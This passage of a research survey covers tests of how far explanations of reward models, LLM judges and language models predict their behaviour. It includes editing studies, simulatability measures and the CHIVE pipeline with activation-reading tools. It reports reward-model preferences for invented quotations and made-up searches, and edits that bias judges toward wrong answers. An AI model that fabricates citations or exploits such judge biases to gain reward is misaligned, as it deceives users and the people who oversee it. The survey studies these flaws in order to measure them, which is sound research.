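### A correct hypothesis that is too narrow

One of the 17 hypotheses came from prompts about plausible-sounding events that never happened. It described responses that support their answer with a short, uncited quotation from a named official or agency. In one example, a user asked whether an update to the video game Elden Ring secretly let PlayStation and PC users play together. The original response was that the model couldn't verify this. The rewriter added an invented statement from the game's developer denying any such change.

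Wang and colleagues suspected that the preference for quotations was part of a broader one, so they tested invented details of any kind. Responses with such details had an average advantage of 2.52 points. The rewriters were told not to change whether a response refused or complied. Otherwise, they could have turned "I can't verify that" into a confident answer, which would have changed both the factual claims and whether the response complied.

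Another of the 17 hypotheses described responses that claim to have searched for information and report what they found. This looks like another instance of the same preference. Someone who knew only about the quotations could correctly predict the effect of adding one, but wouldn't expect the reward model to favor a made-up search or an invented date. A hypothesis that passes an editing test holds for the edits researchers tried, but it may still describe only part of the preference.

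### When an edit changes too much

All of these results depend on the rewriter. Wang and colleagues told theirs to make minimal changes, keep the length and style about the same, and leave any mistakes in place. They found that for 16 of the 17 hypotheses, more than 91 percent of the edited responses had the intended attribute. The figure was 77 percent for the other hypothesis, which concerned long bullet points in TikTok ideas. A language model graded the edits on how well they avoided unnecessary changes and gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10. Another model, shown only the original and edited responses, could usually identify the intended attribute.

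Some edits still changed more than one thing. One hypothesis was that the reward model favors responses that suggest talking to a mental health professional if the topic is distressing. A user asked for confirmation that airplane trails are a cover for population control, and the original response was "I can't help with that." Adding the suggestion lengthened the response from 5 words to 18 and made a curt refusal warmer. If the score rose, the cause could be the suggestion, the length or the warmth.

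Using three rewriters protects against the quirks of any one of them, but does little about changes that all three would make. For example, any rewriter has to add words to make a response include a suggestion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that an edit changes only the attribute being tested.

### Rewriting twice

Rewriters also often fix errors that aren't part of the requested edit. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it is asked to change. To show how much this can matter, they used an attribute that should have no effect, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, and scored them with the reward model FsfairX.

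One of these reviews began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The 2-point rise therefore doesn't show that starting with a vowel lowered the score, since fixing the typos could have raised it.

The solution that Reber and colleagues propose is to rewrite the response a second time, restoring the attribute, and then ignore the original. For a response that has the attribute to begin with:

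effect = score after removing and restoring it − score after removing it

For a response that starts without the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then takes it away:

effect = score after adding it − score after adding and removing it

The movie review scored −5.6 again after GPT-4o restored the opening "It". The estimated effect of starting with a vowel is therefore −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Both versions had gone through the rewriter, so neither had typos. As the researchers added more typos across the whole dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite became more and more negative, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero.

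The method is also affordable. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right average effect under two assumptions. Side effects must follow the same pattern whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it, and their influence on the score must not depend on whether the attribute is present. Correcting typos plausibly meets both assumptions. The suggestion to see a mental health professional doesn't meet the first, because adding it lengthens a response and removing it shortens one, so double rewriting would still mix the effect of the suggestion with the effect of length.

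Correcting for side effects can change the conclusion about a reward model. When Reber and colleagues compared existing responses, several leading reward models seemed to strongly prefer longer ones. When they used double rewriting, the estimated effect was much smaller, and they suggest that this well-known bias may be mostly an artifact of poor measurement. That probably isn't true of reward models in general, since Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence.

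### Training an explainer on the results of edits

The methods so far use edits only to filter hypotheses that an explainer has already proposed. He et al. also use the results of the edits to train the explainer, so that it proposes better hypotheses for response pairs it hasn't seen.

A small language model, trained to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, proposes several hypotheses for each of 4,000 response pairs. A rewriter tests each hypothesis by adding the proposed behavior to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the hypothesis is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. To keep the edits small, a language model first marks the phrases that show the behavior, and the rewriter uses them as a guide.

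Hypotheses that pass in both directions become examples of good explanations, and an equal number of hypotheses that fail in at least one direction become examples of bad ones. Direct preference optimization then trains the explainer on these examples, making it more likely to produce good explanations.

Requiring success in both directions gives some protection against the side effects of editing. If a rewriter always improves the text a little, the test in which the score should rise becomes easier to pass, but the one in which it should fall becomes harder. A false hypothesis is therefore less likely to pass both.

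He and colleagues evaluated the explainers on 300 new response pairs, with three hypotheses for each. These are the results for FsfairX, in percent:

| Source of the hypotheses | Adding the behavior raised the score | Removing it lowered the score | Both | A judge using the hypothesis picked the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from a fixed list of 15 attributes | 27 | 28 | 21 | 74 |
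| GPT-4o, in its own words | 46 | 44 | 36 | 75 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training on edits | 45 | 42 | 32 | 74 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on edits | 65 | 59 | 48 | 92 |

Training on edits improved a small model enough that it performed much better than GPT-4o, its teacher model. The same happened with two other target models and two other explainers, though the gains varied. After training, 38 to 48 percent of hypotheses passed the test in both directions.

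The first row uses the attributes from Jiang and colleagues but doesn't fully test their method, which edits the response along every attribute and observes the result. Here, GPT-4o had to guess which three attributes mattered. A label such as "verbosity" also doesn't specify whether more of it raises or lowers the reward model's score.

The test counts any change in the expected direction, however small, as a success. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about a quarter of hypotheses would pass both tests by luck. Forty-eight percent is well above that, but not high for explanations meant to identify what the reward model responds to.

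The last column, which rises from 74 to 92 percent, measures whether a hypothesis describes a real difference between the two responses. A language model was given one hypothesis and both responses, and picked the response that should score higher if that hypothesis were the only criterion. Its choice counted as correct if it matched the target model's preference. The explainer had already seen both responses and which one had won when it wrote the hypothesis, so the measure doesn't show whether the hypothesis predicts the outcome for a new pair.

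Suppose the winning response has a numbered list and the losing one doesn't. The hypothesis "favors numbered lists" would correctly predict the winner even if the reward model scored the responses only on factual accuracy. This is how 92 percent of hypotheses can point to the right response while fewer than half pass both editing tests.

Some of the failed hypotheses must be like that one, describing a difference that doesn't affect the reward model's scores. Others may be correct, but the edits couldn't test them properly. The instructions tell the rewriter not to fix mistakes or add new facts, reasoning or examples. This keeps the edits small but makes it hard to add a behavior such as "supports claims with concrete examples". A side effect of the edit can also hide a real but weak preference.

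An edit can change the score as predicted for more than one reason. In an example from He and colleagues, the hypothesis is that the reward model favors asking the user what type of wave they mean. The lower-scoring response ended with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. The rewriter replaced that question with one asking whether the user meant water waves, sound waves or something else, and the score rose by 2.47 points. Deleting a request for clarification from the higher-scoring response lowered its score by only 0.31. Much of the 2.47-point gain may therefore have come from removing the irrelevant question.

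Training on results like these teaches the explainer to propose hypotheses that pass this kind of editing test, which could favor behaviors that are easy to edit over ones that matter more. He and colleagues used different rewriters for training and evaluation, which reduces the risk that the explainer had merely adapted to one rewriter. However, both rewriters came from OpenAI and may edit in similar ways.

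### Editing wrong answers to test LLM judges

Researchers can check whether an edit causes an LLM judge to make more mistakes. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) use pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and edit only the wrong one. If adding an attribute makes the judge choose wrong answers more often, they conclude that the judge is biased toward that attribute.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, runs the search. It starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and edits wrong answers to exploit them. When the judge picks one of these answers, it is prompted to explain its choice and then elaborate on the explanation. Qwen2.5-72B uses this text to propose new biases that might account for the mistake. It then tests each new bias on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, math and code. If the judge's error rate goes up, the bias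 joins the list for the next round.

Lai and colleagues tested seven fairly small judges this way and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. The edits raised the judges' average error rate from 42.5 to 49.4 percent, which is close to guessing.

Any increase in errors is enough for a bias to be accepted, which is a much weaker standard than the one Wang and colleagues use. For the judge Qwen3-8B, one accepted bias was "moral licensing", in which good behavior seems to excuse bad behavior. It raised the error rate from 36.7 to 37.1 percent, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. This increase is no larger than the variation between rounds, since the judge's error rate on the unedited pairs was also 37.1 percent in later rounds. The number of biases found is therefore probably too high.

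Other edits had much larger effects. "Elaboration bias" raised the error rate to 46.8 percent and "educational value bias" to 45.7 percent. But both attributes are vague, and adding either would tend to make an answer longer.

Lai and colleagues tested whether length was responsible by shortening the edited answers to roughly their original length, using a different set of pairs, RewardBench. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the error rate rose from 24.9 percent on the original pairs to 46.4 percent after the edits, then fell to 27.9 percent after the shortening. For a judge from Mistral, the figures were 34.7, 54.7 and 36.1 percent.

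Cutting the answers short removed most of the increase but not all of it, so they conclude that longer answers don't fully explain it. But cutting an answer short can also remove the added attribute and leave the answer incomplete, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of the attribute.

Edits that accidentally made wrong answers right can explain little of the increase in errors, because the share of pairs in which the two answers agreed rose only from 6.6 to 8.5 percent.

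Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in their smallest judge to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o's error rate was 36.7 percent on the original JudgeBench and 74.7 percent on the new one. The edits may not account for all of the increase, because the new benchmark includes only edited pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, had judged wrongly in both orders of presentation. Some of those pairs may have been difficult before anyone edited them.

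## How do researchers measure whether an explanation helps prediction?

An editing test can show that an attribute affects a target model's choices, but not how much this knowledge helps someone anticipate them. The attribute may have only a small effect, or the explanation may leave out something more important. To measure the help directly, researchers have a predictor, either a person or a language model, guess the target model's behavior on new inputs, once without the explanation and once with it. The improvement is the simulatability gain:

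simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Most of this research is about language models' answers to questions, not reward models' scores, but the test works for any behavior a predictor can guess.

### Guessing before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of small neural networks. Some networks labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students first studied examples of a network's behavior and predicted its output for new inputs. They then saw explanations of the same examples and predicted again. In another version of the test, they saw one input with its output and predicted the network's output for an edited version of that input.

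Earlier experiments let people predict a network's output without understanding how it behaved. Some explained the same output that people had to predict, so Hase and Bansal used different inputs for the explanations and the predictions. They also balanced cases where the network was right against cases where it was wrong, because otherwise students could do well by working out the correct answer themselves. Students had to answer every question, because if they could skip some, an explanation that covered only a few cases might have looked better than it was.

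Under these conditions, few explanations clearly helped. The largest gain, 11 percentage points on the income task, came from LIME, a method that lists the features that most influenced an output. On movie reviews, none of the five methods had a clear effect.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Explanations in plain language often state the output they are supposed to explain. Suppose a model is asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. It picks "exhaustion" and explains that running too hard is likely to leave you exhausted. A predictor can name the model's answer from the explanation alone, without learning anything about how the model chose it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Discarding every leaking explanation would leave very little to study, since even human-written explanations leaked about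 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another.

They instead had a small language model make three guesses about each output: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation leaks if the guess from the explanation alone is right. They then calculated the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and averaged the two:

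leakage-adjusted gain = ½ × (gain when the explanation leaks + gain when it doesn't)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. The explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 60 to 100 percent on those 90 cases and lower it from 60 to 40 percent on the other 10. The ordinary gain is 34 points, but the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is (40 − 20)/2 = 10 points.

The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. With one model's explanations, the predictor was 94 percent accurate on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but the adjusted gain was −16 points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the predictor. The drawback is that both groups count equally regardless of size, so when 97 percent of explanations leak, half the score depends on the remaining 3 percent.

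### Asking about related questions

Another way to deal with leakage is to ask about a different input from the one the model explained. If a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too. Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions like this one, and people or GPT-4 judge which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The first of their two measures is precision:

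precision = questions where the target model gives the implied answer / questions where the explanation implies an answer

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten related questions and the model gives five of those answers, its precision is 5/6, or 83 percent.

An explanation could get high precision by applying only to near copies of the original question. The second measure, generality, therefore captures the variety of questions to which an explanation implies an answer. It is 1 minus the average similarity between those questions. Generality and precision were unrelated, so an explanation that applies to more varied questions isn't necessarily more or less reliable.

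Precision averaged about 80 percent on factual yes-or-no questions and was between 85 and 93 percent when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to pick the better of two responses. The measure also detects bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it hadn't chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent.

However, precision has no baseline for comparison. The models answered the original factual questions correctly about 76 percent of the time, so a predictor who knew the facts might have come close to 80 percent precision without reading any explanation.

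### ALMANACS and its null result

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark that included the missing baseline. Its questions cover 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, and have no objectively correct answer, so a predictor can't succeed just by knowing the facts.

Each question came from a template with five blanks, and each blank had 15 possible phrases. Some phrases appeared only in the test questions, which made it harder to predict by copying the answer to a similar question. The predictor, GPT-4, saw ten similar questions with the target model's probability of answering yes to each, then predicted that probability for a new question. In some conditions, the ten examples also came with explanations, which were either the target model's own reasoning, a similar question that had received a different answer, or one of two kinds of lists of influential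 words.

The main score was KL divergence, which is 0 for perfect predictions and rises as the predicted probabilities move away from the real ones. None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved the predictions. For Flan-Alpaca, a model with 3 billion parameters, the average divergence was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For Vicuna, with 7 billion, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them.

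GPT-4 might have been unable to use explanations, so Mills and colleagues also tested it on an artificial target, a simple formula they knew. A vague but accurate description of the formula lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use good explanations, at least when the target was simple.

### How much of the gap an explanation closes

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare. A predictor that is already right 80 percent of the time can improve by at most 20 points, while one that is right 60 percent of the time can improve by 40. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

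NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanation closes 30 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy. The same 6-point rise from 60 percent would close only 15 percent. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions less accurate.

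The division makes the result unstable when the predictor is already very accurate. At 95 percent accuracy, a chance difference of 1 percentage point changes the NSG by 20 percentage points.

Unlike ALMANACS, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped prediction for all 18 models they studied. Their models were newer, and the predictor guessed the model's answer to a question very similar to the one it had explained. The subject matter also differed. Most questions required a prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease, from a short list of facts.

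How much explanations help seems to depend heavily on the subject. Average NSG was 43 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas. Explanations from Gemma-3-12B made predictions on the moral dilemmas worse, with an NSG of −30 percent. The moral dilemmas are the questions most like those in ALMANACS, so its null result may still hold for many questions that have no right answer.

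### Choosing the questions

Mayne and colleagues describe three ways in which badly chosen counterfactuals can spoil the test.

- **Too small a change.** Changing one detail at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how several considerations combine.
- **An incoherent change.** One automated method changed a breast cancer patient's age to between 30 and 39 but left in the statement that she had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about an impossible patient reveals little about how it treats real ones.
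- **A test of knowledge.** Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. The explanation doesn't mention this, so a wrong guess says little about its quality.

To avoid these problems, the researchers mostly used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. When they varied this limit for one model, Qwen3-32B, the NSG fell as more features could differ. A good result therefore applies only to inputs close to the one the model explained.

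Predictors can also succeed by assuming the target model agrees with them. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) prevented this by selecting related questions on which the predictor and the target model gave different answers. This forces the predictor to rely on the explanation, but it also makes the questions unusually hard, so accuracy on them doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

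Researchers trained models to write reasoning that helps a predictor, and the measured improvement depended on the counterfactuals used in the test. In one test, they added a cue to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the predictor had to judge whether the model would answer differently without it. Training raised the score on this test by about 35 points, but it raised accuracy on more general related questions by only 2 points.

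### Choosing the predictor

Mayne and colleagues used five language models as predictors. The last column below is calculated from their averages.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
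| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The more accurate predictors gained less from explanations, even after normalization, so NSG figures from studies with different predictors are not directly comparable. Rankings are more stable, since the five predictors largely agreed on which models' explanations helped most.

Part of the gain came from fewer false predictions that the target model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 20 percent of the time with it. Some of this improvement may have little to do with the explanation's specific content, since any confident defense of the original answer could lead a predictor to expect the same answer again.

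Whether an explanation helps can also depend on the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain themselves and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

People seem to benefit much less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

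When language models made the predictions, the average gain was about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. These figures cover more target models and questions than the human study, so the comparison isn't exact. The language models also had to decide whether they had enough information to answer, so some of their gain may come from attempting more questions once they had an explanation.

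Whether a language model can substitute for a person in these tests depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but their task was only to say which answer an explanation implied. In Hong and Roth's study, which required guessing what the model being explained would actually answer, a language model's guesses matched people's only about 60 percent of the time. An improvement in a language model's predictions is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a human user.

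### When the target model is inconsistent

No explanation can make a model perfectly predictable if the model answers the same question differently on different runs. The resulting limit on accuracy is called a noise ceiling. To estimate it, Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times on each question and calculated how accurate a predictor would be if it always guessed the model's most common answer.

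The highest possible NSG was 78 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma-3-27B, but the measured values were 36 and 35 percent. Inconsistency therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall in either model. Although the measured values are nearly equal, Qwen's explanations achieved 46 percent of the highest possible NSG and Gemma's achieved 38 percent.

A model might also truthfully explain that it had no firm preference. In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily. If that is true, the best prediction is that it could choose either option in a similar dilemma, but NSG requires a single answer. ALMANACS handles this better because its predictors give probabilities.

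### From yes-or-no answers to free text

A correct guess is harder to define when the target model writes freely, because nobody can predict the exact wording of, say, a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into small pieces and checked how many held for the model's next output.

Suppose GPT-4 Turbo summarizes a news article and explains that a summary should include the key event, the date, the place and a quotation. A reader can then expect its summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording. If the article contains all four elements and the summary includes three of them, the precision is 0.75.

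The procedure is slightly different for medical advice, because the explanation links a patient's symptoms to suggestions. The new patient must have the details that the explanation mentions, and precision is the share of the explanation's suggestions that appear in the new advice.

When people checked the outputs, average precision was between 0.81 and 0.89 for news summaries but only between 0.51 and 0.59 for medical advice. The procedure also worked less well for medical advice. GPT-4 Turbo split 96 percent of the news explanations correctly but only 57 percent of the medical ones, and just 52 of the 90 medical counterfactuals it wrote contained all the necessary details. As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its earlier explanation while it wrote the new output. Precision rose to 1.00, which suggests that the medical scores were low mostly because the model did not follow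 its own explanations.

They suggest that the test suits skills, such as summarizing, better than tasks that depend on knowledge. But the high scores for news overstate how much the explanations help, because readers would expect almost any summary to include the key event, and precision isn't adjusted for what they could have predicted without the explanation.

### Gains from an explanation that isn't the cause

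Even a real gain doesn't show that the explanation identifies what drove the model's behavior. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied three small models that answered questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini had to predict a model's answer to another question about the same passage. When it could read Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning, the share of Llama's answers it predicted exactly rose by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning also improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

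About three-quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on the reasoning coming from the target model. The models may reason alike, but the reasoning could also help by revealing the right answer. In one case, GPT-5-mini first predicted that a model would give a date when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

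The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps prediction. Hong and Roth used a separate method to find the parts of the passage that most influenced Llama's answers. Quoting the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 17 points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. Having GPT-4o-mini turn the selected evidence into a fluent explanation raised accuracy by less than 2 points. So the gain depends partly on how much useful text the predictor receives, even when the same method selects the evidence.

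A stricter control gives the predictor another model's explanation of the same answer instead of no explanation. If the predictor still does better with the target model's own explanation, that is better evidence that the explanation contains information specific to the target model.

### Failures that an average hides

Hase and Potts call an explanation actively helpful if the predictor is right only with it, and actively harmful if the predictor is right only without it. The simulatability gain is the rate of actively helpful explanations minus the rate of actively harmful ones. A gain of 6 points could mean that explanations helped in 6 cases out of 100 and harmed in none, or that they helped in 16 and harmed in 10.

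An explanation can make a prediction worse. One volunteer who was predicting GPT-4's answers read an explanation about mail carriers that compared their work with more dangerous jobs. The volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and abandoned a correct prediction.

Mayne and colleagues count an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 15 percent of cases for the models they list, including 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2. The count may overstate the harm because it can include cases that all five would have got wrong without the explanation. Still, they acknowledge that an average like NSG may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. A positive average doesn't show how often explanations turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, which someone trying to foresee a rare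 but dangerous choice needs to know.

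## Do explanations predict behavior found in real conversations, and does looking inside the model help?

Researchers usually test explanations on questions they wrote or selected, such as moral dilemmas and patient records. In real conversations, models also do odd things that nobody planned, for unknown reasons. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline that finds such behavior and works out what in the prompt triggers it. They then tested three tools that read a model's activations, and none helped predict how the model would respond to changes in the prompt.

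### How CHIVE investigates a behavior

The pipeline, published in August 2026, is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It edits the user's prompt rather than the model's response, and has four steps.

First, the target model answers each prompt 30 times. About 91 percent of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The rest come from datasets in which the model has a system prompt or can use tools.

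Second, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses and rates how unexpected the behavior is on a scale from 1 to 5. A behavior is investigated further if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows the behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers this question for every response in the investigation, so the rates before and after an edit are comparable.

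Third, an investigator agent, again Opus 4.6, looks for the cause. It runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects a new batch of responses and measures how often the behavior occurs. It then writes an explanation and lists the alternatives it counts as ruled out.

Fourth, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. For the data used to evaluate tools, Karvonen and colleagues kept investigations that averaged at least 8 over five reviews. The judge took no part in the investigation, but it is the same model as the investigator, Opus 4.6, so it may miss the same errors.

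An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the reviews. A lighter version, with 10 responses per batch and a single review, costs about $0.90. Neither figure includes running the target model.

Small details can cause such behavior. In one investigation, a target model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" triggered the change, and the story stayed a comedy when the investigator replaced "I'm hooked on" with "I love".

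### A compelling explanation that may be incomplete

In the randomNum case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a function returns. The investigator's explanation was that parameter names that suggest a range, such as max and min, mislead the model. These are some of its experiments:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
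| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |

The names clearly matter, and the surrounding code doesn't seem to. The last row is harder to interpret. The investigator had considered whether Gemma was avoiding mentioning a bug in order to be helpful, but rejected this idea because the error persisted when Gemma was asked to look for bugs. However, that request halved the error rate. Perhaps it made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully, or perhaps the rejected idea was partly right.

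Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as correct answers. A weak investigator may choose less interesting edits, but their measured effects are still valid answers.

### Turning edits into test questions

Each investigation provides up to four claims for a predictor to judge. A claim describes a behavior and an edit, and states that the edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard claims with changes in between.

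The gap between the thresholds is wide to allow for chance. If a behavior occurs about half the time, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt will differ by at least 15 percentage points roughly a quarter of the time, but hardly ever by 50. In the randomNum case, renaming the parameters to a and b gives a true claim, and removing the surrounding code gives a false one. Asking for bugs gives neither, because its effect falls between the thresholds.

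The false claims are not easy to dismiss, since each one tests a cause the investigator had thought plausible. The model that describes the edit isn't shown the result, so its wording can't reveal the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims that they would not expect anyone to predict. Some involved unstable behaviors, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. Others involved edits that changed several things at once, or effects that did not recur when another agent repeated the edit. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma. The main result was the same with all the claims included.

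### Three tools for reading activations

The sparse autoencoders work like the one Movva et al. used, but their input is a language model's activations instead of differences between embeddings. At each token (a word or part of a word), they show the labels of the active features.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains models, called oracles, to answer questions about a target model's activations. The method adds the target's activations to the oracle's own at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt. The oracles trained on about a million examples, with tasks that included answering questions about the target's system prompt, classifying text, and predicting the words just before or after the activations.

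They warn that the oracles often guess wrong and will answer even when they have little information. Correct answers can also mislead. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, in which case the user learns nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the text.

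A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both models to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. They measure success as:

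fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and guessing the mean every time gives 0. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so accurate reconstruction is used as a substitute. But a description can contain false statements and still allow accurate reconstruction. Given text about a historical dynasty, for instance, the description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training.

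### No improvement from any tool

Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools by giving a predictor a conversation and a claim, and asking for the probability that the claim was true. One version of the predictor had no tools. Each of the others could use one tool up to five times. The version with an activation oracle could ask it about part of the conversation, and the rest could request their tool's output at up to 32 tokens per call.

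These are the AUC scores for predicting Gemma's behavior, with three different models as the predictor:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

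A capable model could therefore predict many of the edits' effects just by reading the conversation, and no tool improved on this. Two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Allowing more tool calls or tokens didn't change the result, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings.

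Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the failure. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on natural-language autoencoders, so they had good reason to want the tools to succeed.

The predictor did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its yes-or-no prediction on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones. More than four-fifths of these changes were to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. The tool made Opus less likely to predict a change, but no better at identifying which edits would cause one.

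### Descriptions without causes

The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behavior it affected, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that the feature caused the behavior. It found one for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6 percent. Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had requested, raised this to 1.2 percent.

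Weaker clues were more common. At least one description supported the proposed connection for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. Adding these clues to the prediction from the conversation alone raised the AUC by only 0.001, so they seem to have mostly repeated what the predictor could already read in the conversation.

Sometimes a tool did reveal something useful. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The code had come from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, and the predictor at first expected that removing signs of decompilation would change Gemma's explanation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned preventing optimization and never mentioned decompilers, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorized the association and would repeat the mistake.

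In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and the behavior disappeared when the investigator changed that setting. From the conversation alone, the predictor gave a 56 percent probability that the change would affect the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions wrongly suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its estimate to 32 percent.

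### What the experiment leaves open

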